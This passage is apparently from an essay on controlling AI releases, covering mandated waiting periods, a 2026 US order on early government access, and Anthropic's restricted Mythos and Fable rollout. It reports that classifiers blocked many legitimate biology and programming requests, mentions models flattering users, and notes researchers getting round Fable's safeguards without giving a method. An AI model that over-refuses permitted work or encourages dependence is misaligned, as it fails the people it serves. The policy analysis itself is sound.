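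The developer could continue training the model during the wait. annawang considered forbidding this but thought a ban would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could approve a version early in an emergency, for example if a newly corrected model could counter one that was already doing damage. This exception is necessary because a waiting rule delays corrected models as well as faulty ones. The rule would not have delayed OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, since the older version had been in use for weeks.

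A fixed waiting period is easy to check, but a company can let it pass without learning much. Waiting until the model meets some condition bases the delay on evidence, but whoever judges the condition can end the delay early. The most sensible rule would probably combine a minimum number of days with a list of tests.

The US government has a much weaker arrangement. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, AI companies can volunteer to give it early access to their most capable models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The access can last up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The order, the White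 House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by promising not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation.

The order doesn't guarantee any time for observation, because companies do not have to take part and 30 days is a maximum. If a company gives the full 30 days, experts can learn a lot about whether a model is good at hacking, because they can test for that ability directly. But the period is too short to find out whether the model makes people dependent over three months.

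Later in June, the Trump administration went further than the order and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at first. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). This allows close control over who is exposed, but it also makes officials responsible for choosing a private company's customers.

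### Holding strong models to selected users

The best-documented recent example of a deliberate limit on access is Anthropic's Mythos series. In the document accompanying the first model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to make the model generally available because its abilities had increased so much. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that instead gave the model first to organisations that build or defend important software.

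| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, get Mythos Preview |
| Between April and June | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and the selected organisations get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off both models after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
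| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| November | A later version, Mythos 5.2, is still only for vetted organisations |

The figure of 150 comes from Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and the position in November comes from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on good enough safeguards. About two months later, it judged that the safeguards were good enough.

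Anthropic also used the interval to prepare, doubling the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The selected organisations could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software before the public had a model with similar abilities. Such a head start can make later exposure less harmful even if it reveals no new fault in the model.

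Some critics see restricted releases as good advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's early handling of GPT-2, which OpenAI promoted while warning that it was too risky to share, and notes that society has since adjusted to much stronger models. The comparison is a fair warning against taking a developer's word for the danger, but the evidence was more concrete for Mythos than for GPT-2. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

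Restricted use lasted two months, but within three days of the public launch the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. It barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government acted much faster than Ofcom or NHTSA did in their inquiries, so regulators are not always slow. But its letter did not explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a minor weakness. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the government's evidence.

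The public lost access to Fable for 19 days, and the organisations using Mythos to defend their systems lost access for at least two weeks. The corrected version also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The restrictions had other drawbacks from the beginning. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use to Project Glasswing and its other early users, and gave up potential revenue from selling Mythos Preview to everyone. At launch, Fable's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including many from legitimate researchers. Anthropic also reduced its customers' privacy when it began keeping all conversations with these models for 30 days to investigate attacks.

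Choosing the first users also means choosing who benefits. Some of the world's largest technology companies received Mythos months before smaller firms could expect access, although a small firm's software may be just as vulnerable.

Selected users are also a poor sample of the public. Security teams can show how well a model finds software flaws, but they are unlikely to turn to it for comfort or ask it whether to leave a partner. The two months before Fable's release were useful for studying cyberattacks but could have revealed very little about flattery or emotional dependence among the millions who would use the public version.
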